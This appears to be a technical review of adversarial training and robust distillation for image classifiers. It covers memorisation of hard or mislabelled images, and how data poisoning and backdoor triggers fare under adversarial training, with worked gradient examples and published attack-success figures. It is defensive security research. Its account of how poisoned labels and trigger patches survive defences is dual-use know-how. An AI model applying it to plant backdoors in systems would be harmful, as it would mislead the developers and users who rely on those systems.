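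*Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp needs much more compute than ordinary training, and that a version held to the ordinary compute budget performs far worse. Adversarial examples may also help when training data is scarce. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), adding them to a deliberately reduced training set raised clean test accuracy by about one point on average.

None of this is evidence that AdvProp would stop a network from memorising poisoned samples. It trains on every unmodified image with the dataset's own label, so the network has as much opportunity to memorise a mislabelled image as it does in ordinary training. Its perturbation budgets are also small, between 1 and 4 brightness levels out of 255. Higher clean accuracy is, if anything, weak evidence of more memorisation, because Feldman and Zhang found that memorised images improve test accuracy.

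Adversarial training aims to improve robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it raises it from practically zero to around 50%. Robust accuracy also generalises worst, with the largest gap between training and test data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes this as a persistent challenge and cites results that robust learning can need significantly more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. This is consistent with the difficulty of atypical images, where the network has only one or a few examples from which to learn how a rare type looks under every allowed perturbation.

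The results are more favourable on shifted data. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 7.0 points, to 44.7%, on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified but unusually difficult photographs. It also raised accuracy by 4.8 points, to 26.6%, on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images keep their shapes but lose their natural textures, and reduced a standard measure of error on artificially corrupted images by 6.5 points. The gain on ordinary test images was only 0.7 points. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a similar benefit for audio. Xie and colleagues attribute AdvProp's gains to features that the network learns from adversarial examples. Earlier work had found that these features depend more on shape and less on texture.

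## Adversarially robust distillation and the teacher's effect on memorisation

Adversarial training assigns the dataset's label with full confidence to every point in the ball around an image. This is one suspected cause of robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training. Distillation replaces the dataset's label with a teacher's soft label, and the choice of teacher strongly affects what the student memorises. With one kind of teacher, the student leaves many difficult images unfitted and is more robust as a result, while another kind leaves it memorising about as much as it would without a teacher.

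### The ARD objective

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced ARD to make small networks robust, since phones and cheap servers often can't run large ones. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\, \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p^{(T)}_{\theta}(x')\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell\big(p^{(T)}_{\theta}(x), y\big) \Big], \qquad x' = \arg\max_{x'' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \ell\big(p^{(T)}_{\theta}(x''), y\big).$$

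The KL term compares the student's output on the perturbed image $x'$ with the teacher's output on the clean image $x$. The student therefore has to match the teacher's answer at $x$ throughout the ball around it. Since the teacher only processes clean images, a developer can compute its outputs once and store them. Goldblum and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the perturbed image, but this lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

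The second term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, using the dataset's label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in plain distillation. Its default value is 1, which removes the label loss, but the CIFAR-100 experiments used 0.93.

The temperature $T$ was 30 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100. A temperature of 30 makes soft labels very flat. For example, it turns scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck into probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.

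The dataset's label also appears in the definition of $x'$, because the attack looks for the point in the ball where the student does worst at predicting $y$. So even when $\alpha = 1$ and the label isn't part of the student's target, a false label still affects training by determining the direction of the perturbation.

The training loop is the same as in PGD-based training, with ten attack steps and a budget of 8/255, except that the optimiser uses the loss above. The teacher's weights stay fixed. Training a small MobileNetV2 this way took 41.06 hours on one graphics card, almost the same as adversarial training (41.09 hours). Plain distillation took 5.13 hours.

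*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) introduced RSLAD. According to *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023), RSLAD replaces the hard labels in ARD's loss with the teacher's soft labels, so a poisoned label can reach the student only through the teacher. In the 2021 paper's tests, a ResNet-18 student was most robust when RSLAD's losses replaced ARD's in both the attack and the weight update. Another variant, IAD, relies on the teacher only for examples where the teacher seems reliable. This could backfire on poisoned data, because a method that judged reliability by the dataset's label would treat a clean teacher as unreliable on exactly the mislabelled images.

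### What ARD achieved

In the first CIFAR-10 results, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had a robust accuracy of 44.46% against a 20-step PGD attack. A MobileNetV2 student trained by plain distillation from this teacher, with no adversarial examples, reached 38.21%. With ARD, the same student reached 50.22%. It outperformed its teacher partly because the teacher was weak. The ResNet-18 of Dong and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 52.64% at its best under ordinary PGD-based training.

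Goldblum and colleagues found that plain distillation did much worse with a larger teacher, a WRN-34-10 with about 20 times as many parameters as the student.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | MobileNetV2 after plain distillation | MobileNetV2 after ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD-based | 44.46% | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, PGD-based | 45.75% | 5.46% | – |
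| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, TRADES | 56.61% | 21.69% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10, PGD-based | 28.36% | 1.30% | 27.64% |

For comparison, adversarial training without a teacher gave MobileNetV2 a robust accuracy of 46.90% on CIFAR-10 and 22.80% on CIFAR-100.

Plain distillation can fail because it only matches outputs at the training images, and two networks that agree on an image can still respond very differently to small changes in it. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested this idea by penalising differences between the input gradients of student and teacher, which pushes the student to respond to such changes as the teacher does. On CIFAR-10 this raised the student's robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81% and slightly improved its clean accuracy. In their setting, ARD did not converge on the much larger ImageNet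 dataset.

The dataset's labels have a strong effect even at a very low weight. In plain distillation from the ResNet-18 teacher, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.99 cut the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36% and raised its clean accuracy from 76.86% to 82.93%. At $\alpha = 0.95$, robust accuracy fell to 9.65%. The student seems to quickly stop matching the teacher once it can lower its loss by fitting the labels. This matters for poisoning because a developer might add a little label loss to recover some clean accuracy, which would also train the student on the poisoned labels.

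### The images that a student cannot learn

A more robust teacher doesn't always give a more robust student. Lee and Chung first show this with a teacher and student of the same architecture. They ran PGD-based training on a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and saved two versions, one from the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy and one from the end, after robust overfitting had set in. They used each version as a teacher for a new ResNet-18. The early version reduced robust overfitting in the student, while the late version made it worse. Both teachers came from the same training run, so their different effects must come from what the network learned or memorised in the later epochs.

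Lee and Chung's explanation centres on training images they call robustly unlearnable, which all 60 of their models for a given architecture misclassified under a ten-step PGD attack. They call an image learnable if all 60 models classified it correctly under that attack. They trained the models with six methods, four of which were ARD, each with a different teacher. Even WRN-34-10, the largest network, had 1,559 unlearnable images, compared with 8,979 for MobileNet-V2.

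The number of unlearnable images depends on the perturbation budget as well as the size of the network. For ResNet-18 it was 38 at a budget of 2/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. The network can therefore learn nearly all of these images when it has to keep their labels stable only under very small changes. "Unlearnable" describes a combination of image, network and budget, and does not indicate whether the label is correct.

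To see what the network does with these images if training continues, Lee and Chung shuffled only the labels of the ResNet-18's unlearnable images and ran PGD-based training. The network eventually fitted nearly 100% of the shuffled labels, even under attack. Robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. False labels should have changed this curve if the network had been extracting useful features from the images, so it was probably memorising them in both cases. Shuffling the same number of labels among the learnable images badly damaged robust generalisation.

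The result is itself relevant to poisoning. More than 5,000 images, about a tenth of the dataset, had shuffled labels, and PGD-based training without a teacher memorised almost all of them.

### Why a confident teacher leads to memorisation

Lee and Chung reproduce the effect in a two-layer network that is simple enough to analyse. Each input consists of $P$ patches, and each patch is a list of $d$ numbers. One patch carries the class $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the rest are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. The class patch is $\mu y \mathbf{u}$ in a learnable sample and $\mu y \mathbf{v}$ in an unlearnable one, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions and $\mu$ is the strength of the signal. The student has $m$ filters $w_r$, and its output is

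$$f(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \langle w_r, x_p \rangle^3.$$

A positive output means class $+1$. The filters have no component along $\mathbf{v}$, which models the student's limited capacity. A larger network could use $\mathbf{v}$ as a genuine robust feature, but this student can't detect it.

Both teachers in the analysis classify learnable samples confidently and correctly. The "bad" teacher also uses $\mathbf{v}$, so it does the same on unlearnable samples. The "good" teacher ignores $\mathbf{v}$ and gives each class a probability of one half on unlearnable samples. The names refer only to the teachers' effect on the student, since the bad teacher is the better classifier.

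Write $z$ for the student's output on the perturbed sample multiplied by $y$, so that a positive $z$ is a correct answer, and $\tau$ for the same quantity for the teacher on the clean sample. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the gradient of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - \sigma(\tau),$$

which is the student's probability for the labelled class minus the teacher's. Under a hard label the second term is 1.

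The proof follows this gradient through training. Early on, the learnable samples push the filters towards $\mathbf{u}$, and the student learns this feature after about $1/(\eta \mu^3 \sigma_0)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma_0$ the size of the initial weights. The student then classifies these samples correctly and confidently, so their gradients shrink. The unlearnable samples still have $z$ near 0, because the student can't detect $\mathbf{v}$. With a hard label, their gradient stays at about $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so training keeps pushing $z$ up.

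The only thing left to fit in such a sample is its noise. Let $q$ be a filter's response to one noise patch $\xi$, multiplied by $y$. Since the output depends on the cube of the response, each step raises $q$ by about

$$\frac{3\eta}{2N}\, \|\xi\|^2\, q^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of training samples. The increase is positive and grows with $q$, so growth is slow at first and then very fast. From a starting size of about $\sigma_0 \sigma_n \sqrt{d}$, at least one response becomes large after roughly $N/(\eta \sigma_0 \sigma_n^3 d^{3/2})$ steps. By then the student has memorised the noise in that sample. Since noise patches of different samples are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, fitting one does little to prevent the others from growing.

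At test time, an attacker can add a faint copy of this memorised noise to a new input and outweigh the signal from $\mathbf{u}$, even though the student learned $\mathbf{u}$ correctly. Lee and Chung prove that the robust error on new learnable inputs is then at least about one half.

With a bad teacher, $\sigma(\tau)$ is so close to 1 that the gradient differs from the hard-label gradient by an exponentially small amount, so the student memorises noise as it would with hard labels. With a good teacher, the gradient on an unlearnable sample is $\sigma(z) - 0.5$, which is zero when the student gives both classes equal probability. If noise raises $z$ slightly, the gradient pushes it back down. The noise responses therefore stay near their initial size, and the robust error tends to zero. This guarantee holds for a limited number of steps, but that number exceeds the memorisation time by a factor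 of about $1/(mP q_0^3)$, where $q_0 = \sigma_0\sigma_n\sqrt{d}$ is the small initial response.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem allows at most about $\log d$ unlearnable samples. For CIFAR-10 images, $d$ is 3,072 and $\log d$ is about 8, but ResNet-18 has 5,217 unlearnable images. The proof also needs $d$ to exceed roughly $N^2$, which would be 2.5 billion for 50,000 images. Lee and Chung's own simulation, with 200 samples in 100 dimensions, is well outside this range and still shows the predicted behaviour. The conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary, but for realistic data the evidence comes from experiments, not the theorem.

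The attack used during training is also weaker than the one at test time, because it changes only the patch that carries the class, while the test-time attack can change every patch. Lee and Chung argue that this strengthens their result, since distillation fails even when training is simplified. But a training attack that also perturbed the noise patches might penalise the student for relying on them, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

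The theorem assumes that all labels are correct and that neither teacher has memorised any noise from individual samples, so it doesn't describe a teacher that learned from the poisoned data itself. The experiment with the overfitted ResNet-18 teacher is closer to that situation, though its data weren't poisoned either.

### Tests on real images

To vary the number of unlearnable images, Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which these images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. They trained ResNet-18 students with PGD-based training and with ARD from two teachers, a bad WRN-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 63.38% and a good WRN-34-10 with 56.94%. Robust overfitting worsened with the share of unlearnable images under PGD-based training and under ARD with the bad teacher. The good teacher's student kept its robust test accuracy even at 20%. Its robust training accuracy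 levelled off below 100%, so it did not fit some of the training images.

They also looked at which test images a ResNet-18 loses during robust overfitting. Between the peak and the end of PGD-based training, 10.21% of the test images went from correct to incorrect under attack, while only 3.30% went the other way. The final network still classified more than 95% of the lost images correctly when they were unperturbed. The theory predicts this because memorised noise makes a learned feature easier to override without erasing it.

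If the explanation is right, a developer should be able to pick a teacher by measuring its uncertainty on the unlearnable images. Lee and Chung propose using the entropy of the teacher's output,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c,$$

averaged over those images under attack. With ten classes it ranges from 0, when the teacher gives one class all the probability, to 2.30, when all classes are equally likely. To avoid training 60 models, they used the images that a single PGD-trained network gets wrong at its peak. Across a collection of public robust models, the resulting measure of uncertainty correlated strongly with the robust accuracy of the students, with coefficients above 0.9 in some versions. The teacher's own robust accuracy was no guide.

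The table below compares two teachers. Student results are averages over five distillation methods, including ARD and RSLAD. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

| | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's robust accuracy | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Students' final clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
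| Students' final robust accuracy | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Students' fall in PGD accuracy from peak to end | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

Students distilled from the less robust teacher were about 10 points more robust, and their clean accuracy was no lower. All five methods showed the same pattern, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the details of the loss function. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, where hardly any images are unlearnable, the differences between teachers nearly disappeared.

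This evidence leaves some doubt about whether the teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images in particular is what helps. A teacher that is uncertain about these images may give softer outputs on all images, and the baselines in the comparison, the teacher's clean and robust accuracy, don't separate the two explanations.

An experiment in an earlier paper comes closer to showing that the teacher's confidence itself is harmful. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, gradually mixed the true labels into a good teacher's outputs. As the share of true labels rose, the student's predictions under attack varied more between training sets, and robust overfitting increased. The labels were correct and the teacher was otherwise unchanged, so making its outputs more confident was enough to undo some of the benefit of distillation.

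### Weighting the samples

The same paper proposes a remedy for developers who have to use an overconfident teacher. It gives each training image a weight equal to the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example,

$$w_i = H\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x_i')\big),$$

and multiplies the image's distillation loss by it. Images on which the teacher stays very confident under attack hardly count.

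The weight is meant to reflect whether attacks on the student transfer to the teacher. An adversarial example transfers if the teacher's output on it is closer to the teacher's output under the worst perturbation for the teacher than to its output on the clean image. Attacks transferred for 98.1% and 67.7% of the training images with two good teachers, and for 19.9% and 14.9% with two bad ones. Checking transfer directly would require attacking the teacher too, which takes a lot of compute when the teacher is large, so Lee and Chung use the entropy as a substitute. Their later paper attributes poor transfer to features that the student can't represent.

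The weighting worked well with a very large WRN-94-16 teacher whose own robust accuracy was 73.71%. A ResNet-18 student of this teacher reached 41.66% with ARD and 44.42% with RSLAD, both below the 46.46% that TRADES achieved without a teacher. The same student reached 50.34% with the weighting. With a good teacher, the weighting gained almost nothing, reaching 52.69% against 52.55% for the best existing method.

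Discarding the low-weight images altogether would be simpler. Training on only the 4,839 transferable images gave a robust accuracy of 44.00%, compared with 44.42% from all 50,000, so most of the dataset added surprisingly little robustness under this teacher. Clean accuracy fell more, from 84.28% to 80.70%.

### One poisoned sample under distillation

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a photograph of a cat and labels it "ship". The numbers that follow are illustrative. The temperature is 1, and the student currently gives "ship" a probability of 0.1. As in the two-class model above, the gradient of both the classification loss and the distillation loss with respect to the ship score is the student's probability minus the target probability. Training raises the score when the gradient is negative.

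| Source of the training target | Target probability of "ship" | Gradient on the ship score |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's label | 1 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.90 |
| A teacher trained on clean data | 0.02 | 0.1 − 0.02 = +0.08 |
| An undecided teacher | 0.10 | 0.1 − 0.10 = 0 |
| A teacher trained on the poisoned data | 0.97 | 0.1 − 0.97 = −0.87 |

The hard label pushes the student strongly towards "ship". The clean teacher pushes it weakly away from it, and the undecided teacher doesn't push it either way. The poisoned teacher is almost as harmful as the hard label, so its soft labels give almost no protection.

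These figures assume $\alpha = 1$. With a clean teacher and some label loss, the gradient becomes

$$\alpha\,(0.1 - 0.02) + (1 - \alpha)(0.1 - 1) = 0.98\,\alpha - 0.9,$$

provided that the student's output is the same on the clean and the perturbed image. This is positive only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.92. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the gradient is +0.03, so training still lowers the ship score. At 0.90 it is −0.02, and at 0.50 it is −0.41. A label loss with a weight of only 8% is therefore enough to cancel the teacher's correction, because the false label is so much further from the student's current output than the teacher's answer is.

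In ARD the outputs on the two images will usually differ, and this favours the false label. The attack changes the image to raise the loss on the label "ship", which lowers the probability the student gives to "ship". If that probability is 0.03, the teacher's correction shrinks to 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01, while the label loss on the clean image still contributes −0.90. If we add the two as before, the sum favours "ship" once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.99. The false label also directs the attack towards points where the student is least likely to predict "ship", so training may never correct the points where the student is most likely to predict it.

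RSLAD doesn't have this problem because it replaces the dataset's labels with the teacher's outputs. Lee and Chung's weighting would have a mixed effect. If a poisoned teacher gives the patched cat a probability of 0.97 for "ship" and divides the rest evenly among the other nine classes, its output has an entropy of about 0.20, so the image would get roughly a tenth of the weight of one on which the teacher is very unsure. But ordinary images on which the teacher is confident would lose weight too, so the patched cat might still count for as much as they do. In a variant that aims at higher clean accuracy, low-weight images return through a second distillation term on the clean image, which would bring "ship" back as a target.

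### From unlearnable images to poisoned ones

Unlearnable images differ from poisoned ones, and Lee and Chung don't equate them, so applying their results to poisoning is an inference. An unlearnable image is unaltered and has its original label, but the network lacks the features to classify it robustly. A mislabelled photo of a cat may be an ordinary image that the network would learn easily with the right label.

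The inference is reasonable for a single mislabelled image. Like an unlearnable image, it gives the student no general feature that leads to its label, so the student can fit the label only by memorising details of the image. A teacher that doesn't predict the label removes the pressure to memorise. A clean teacher may even do better on the mislabelled cat than the good teacher does on unlearnable images, because it can predict the correct label with high confidence. But the experiment with shuffled labels suggests that more harm would result if this protection failed, since false labels on learnable images damaged robust generalisation much more than false labels on unlearnable ones did.

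The inference is much weaker for a backdoor. When 250 images carry the same patch and the same false label, the patch resembles the learnable feature $\mathbf{u}$ more than noise. A small network can easily detect it, and a teacher that has learned the trigger will give confident, consistent targets. The student can then fit these targets without memorising anything, so the theorem's explanation of how uncertainty suppresses noise doesn't apply. With a clean teacher and $\alpha = 1$, however, the same 250 images would teach the student to give its usual answers despite the patch. The outcome depends on whether the teacher has learned the trigger, which the teacher's robustness doesn't determine.

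Work on language models supports the first part of this reasoning, at least for distillation without adversarial examples. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled students memorised significantly less training data than models of the same size that were fine-tuned directly. It identifies 696 examples that both the teacher and the directly trained model had memorised but the student had not. It suggests that hard labels force a small model to be confident about text it can't predict, whereas soft labels let it remain uncertain. The student did memorise some examples, mostly easy ones that the teacher had memorised too.

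Soft labels can also carry memorised information. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows this in a deliberately extreme case, where the teacher had memorised data with no structure to learn and the student had the same capacity as the teacher. After the student trained on soft labels for only some of the data, its accuracy on memorised examples it had never seen was well above zero. High temperatures helped the student copy the teacher's whole function instead of just its class labels. ARD's temperature of 30 is high, so removing a poisoned image from the student's data might not fully remove the effect of a teacher that had memorised it. It is unknown whether this happens with photographs and a smaller student.

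There appears to be no published test of ARD itself on poisoned training data. The nearest evidence comes from *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which attacks plain distillation with a clean teacher. The student doesn't use the labels in the training data, so the attacker can't rely on false ones. Instead, the attacker alters images until the teacher assigns them to the target class, then adds a trigger. In the worked example, the attacker would change the cat until the teacher's probability for "ship" rises from 0.02 to nearly 1. The student learned the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 10%, although the teacher remained unaffected.

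A robust teacher would probably resist part of this attack. The attacker can alter images with adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training defends against small perturbations of that kind. The attacker can also use a generative network to make an image of one class look more like another, which can change the image far beyond a budget of 8/255. In that case the teacher's prediction may reasonably describe the altered image, and its robustness would not hinder the attacker.

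## Whether adversarial training weakens or strengthens backdoors in image classifiers

When 250 training images carry the same patch and label, the patch reliably predicts the label, and a network can learn it without memorising any one image. Adversarial training could make the network rely on such a feature less or more. Two groups studied this in detail with image classifiers and reached opposite conclusions. One found that adversarial training made backdoors much stronger, while the other found that it could nearly remove them if the training perturbations could damage the trigger, though clean accuracy fell considerably.

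### Stronger backdoors after adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of identical networks on the same poisoned data, one ordinarily and one adversarially. They deliberately chose a weak clean-label attack, which only pastes a small patch into the bottom-right corner of images from the target class. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They poisoned 5% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or half of the target class. For adversarial training, they used PGD with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

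| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet the attack barely worked against the ordinary network, but it succeeded on about two thirds of triggered images after adversarial training.

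The attacker also needed fewer poisoned images against the adversarially trained network. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time under ordinary training and 88.9% under adversarial training, so 500 poisoned images gave a higher success rate against the robust network than 2,500 did against the ordinary one. When the patch was shrunk to a single pixel, the attack still succeeded 69.8% of the time against the robust network and 31.1% against the ordinary one. When the patch was placed in a random corner of each image, the rates were 95.1% for the robust network and 31.4% for the ordinary one.

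Interval bound propagation, a training method that gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness, also raised backdoor success, from 81.8% to 100% with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, while clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 50.8%. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues found the same pattern with $L_2$ perturbations and with networks twice as wide. Adversarial training that takes only one gradient step raised success on CIFAR-10 less, to 83.7%.

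Factors other than robustness can also strengthen this attack. Adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network, without adversarial training, raised attack success from 64.1% to 99.6% but left robust accuracy at 0%. On MNIST, denoising layers combined with adversarial training gave high robust accuracy and an attack success rate of 20.8%, only slightly above the ordinary network's 17.2%.

### Triggers as robust features

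Weng and colleagues attribute their result to the features a robust network uses. Photographs contain many features, such as fine textures, that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. An ordinary network relies on them heavily. During adversarial training the attack keeps reversing them, so the network has to rely on features that survive, such as the outline of an animal. A backdoor patch also survives, and it always appears with the target label in the poisoned data, so the network can rely on it too.

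This explanation fits clean-label poisoning particularly well. If adversarial training makes feather texture an unreliable clue that an image shows a bird, the trigger patch becomes one of the best remaining clues.

Their direct evidence is fairly weak. They compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction, and found that the robust network's maps followed shapes recognisable to people. This shows that the network uses different features in general, but not how much the change strengthened the patch's effect. Later work on triggered images gives better support. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that PGD needs substantially more steps to change a backdoored model's prediction on a triggered image than on a clean one. Its own experiments, with a budget of 8/255, allow 15 steps for triggered images and 5 for clean ones. Some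 defences use this difference to find poisoned samples.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the success rate of one of Weng and colleagues' triggers from 33.5% to 72.4%, although they describe the trigger as a non-robust feature. It sets the blue channel to zero in a small region, which people hardly notice. But zeroing the blue channel of a bright pixel changes that value by up to 255 levels, while the attack used in adversarial training can change it by at most 8. The trigger is therefore robust to the perturbations used in training, even though it looks faint.

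The NeurIPS meta-reviewer agreed that the phenomenon reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) was interesting but found the "trade-off" framing confusing. The meta-reviewer interpreted the experiments as showing that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers that are consistent with the class, and recommended building the paper around that claim.

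The objection matters because a trade-off suggests that any gain in adversarial robustness makes backdoors worse. Under the narrower claim, adversarial training should weaken any trigger that the training perturbations can destroy, because such a trigger isn't a robust feature. Later work has often repeated the broad version. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper, states as a general observation that models robust to certain adversarial attacks may be more vulnerable to backdoors. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they were not designed for, makes only the more defensible claim that poisoning can be effective under adversarial training. At least one experiment contradicts the broad version on MNIST itself. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training cut the success of an X-shaped trigger from 100% to at most 5%.

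### Effects on other backdoor defences

Many backdoor defences inspect a trained network, so changes to its features can affect these defences too. Weng and colleagues tested two that use activations, the internal signals an image produces in a network, to look for poisoned training images. One ranks the images in a class by how far their activations are from the average, and the other divides the images into two clusters by their activations and removes the suspicious cluster. The table gives the share of removed CIFAR-10 images that were poisoned.

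| Attack and training | Method | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, ordinary | Ranking | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Clean-label, adversarial | Ranking | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Dirty-label, ordinary | Clustering | 100% | 100% | 5.58% |
| Clean-label, adversarial | Clustering | 48.2% | 9.59% | 5.01% |

The results for the adversarially trained network are no better than chance. All the clean-label poisons are in one class, so poisoning 5%, 1% or 0.5% of the dataset means poisoning 50%, 10% or 5% of that class, and removing images from it at random would give almost exactly the numbers in the table. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, the attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time after either method had removed the images it flagged.

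These experiments don't show that adversarial training caused the failure, because the type of poison changed along with the training method. The ordinary network had dirty-label poisons and the robust one had clean-label poisons. Whatever the training method, a bird image with the trigger is harder to spot among other bird images than a mislabelled truck image with the trigger.

The same problem affects a more encouraging result about unlearning. After training, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the network predict a given class, then fine-tunes the network on images that carry this pattern with other labels, so that the network learns to ignore it. Against a complex watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the robust one. On ImageNet, attack success fell from 96.3% to 39.8% in the ordinary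 network and from 49.7% to 4.0% in the robust one. Weng and colleagues show that the pattern recovered from the robust network resembled the real trigger more closely, which plausibly explains the better result. They suggest combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse to protect against both kinds of attack. But they did not test both networks on the same poisons, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from robustness and how much from the clean-label backdoor being easier to remove.

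### Other perturbation sets and larger budgets

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ perturbations and added spatial ones, which move pixels, and perceptual ones, which are limited in how much they may change an image's activations in a network. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, they poisoned 0.5% of the images in the two patch attacks and 5% in the two whole-image attacks.

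With a 3-by-3 checkerboard on correctly labelled images, attack success rose with the $L_\infty$ budget up to 12/255, confirming the earlier finding. At that budget, success was 100% even though clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. At 16/255 the backdoor nearly disappeared, but clean accuracy was down to about 70%. Spatial adversarial training did much better. At 0.025, the smallest budget tested, it cut success to 3.03% and kept clean accuracy at 84.21%.

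A faint overlay of a cartoon cat gave nearly the reverse result. $L_\infty$ training with a budget of only 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, with a clean accuracy of 87.17%. Spatial training left it at about 80%. Training with any of the perturbations easily removed the warping trigger, WaNet, which was designed mainly to be hard to see.

Gao and colleagues describe the earlier findings as incomplete because they "ignored the effects of perturbation budgets". This isn't quite fair, since Weng and colleagues' supplement includes CIFAR-10 training with a budget of 16/255, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time at a clean accuracy of 62.8%. Gao and colleagues got the opposite result with the same budget and dataset. The networks also differed, but the most likely reason is that Weng and colleagues poisoned ten times as many images. A developer can't know how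 many images an attacker has poisoned, so raising the $L_\infty$ budget is an unreliable defence against patches, and it also reduces clean accuracy.

### Pixel arithmetic

The size of the trigger's pixel changes relative to the budget explains much of this pattern. Suppose a patch turns a black pixel white, a change of 255 levels. With a budget of 8, the attack used in training can darken that pixel only to 247. An overlay changes a pixel by $\alpha$ times the difference between the two pictures. If they differ by 100 levels at some pixel and $\alpha = 0.1$, the change there is 10 levels, of which the attack can undo 8.

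| Trigger at one pixel | Change in levels | Share that a budget of 4 can undo | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, black to white | 255 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Overlay, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 20 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Overlay, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 10 | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Overlay, $\alpha = 0.02$ | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PGD can also add the trigger to clean images. Once a network starts to link the cartoon cat with "bird", adding a faint copy of the cat to a truck effectively raises the loss on "truck". PGD will tend to find this perturbation, and training will then pair it with the correct label. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* cites evidence that this happens, since adversarial perturbations of clean images in backdoored models lead disproportionately to the attacker's class. In the example above, a budget of 8 allows a copy of the $\alpha = 0.1$ overlay at about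 80% strength. The same budget allows a copy of the patch with only 3% of its contrast, which the network can easily tell apart from the real trigger.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the overlay in a 2023 journal version of their paper, and the results mostly agree with this account. $L_\infty$ training at 8/255 almost removed the backdoor for $\alpha$ up to 0.15 and reduced it substantially at 0.2. But the arithmetic doesn't fully explain their findings. They used $\alpha = 0.1$ for the cartoon cat in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, and a budget of 4/255 stopped the backdoor even though that budget could undo less than half of the change at many pixels. A budget of 16/255 also removed the checkerboard backdoor in their tests, though it could undo only 6% of a black-to-white change.

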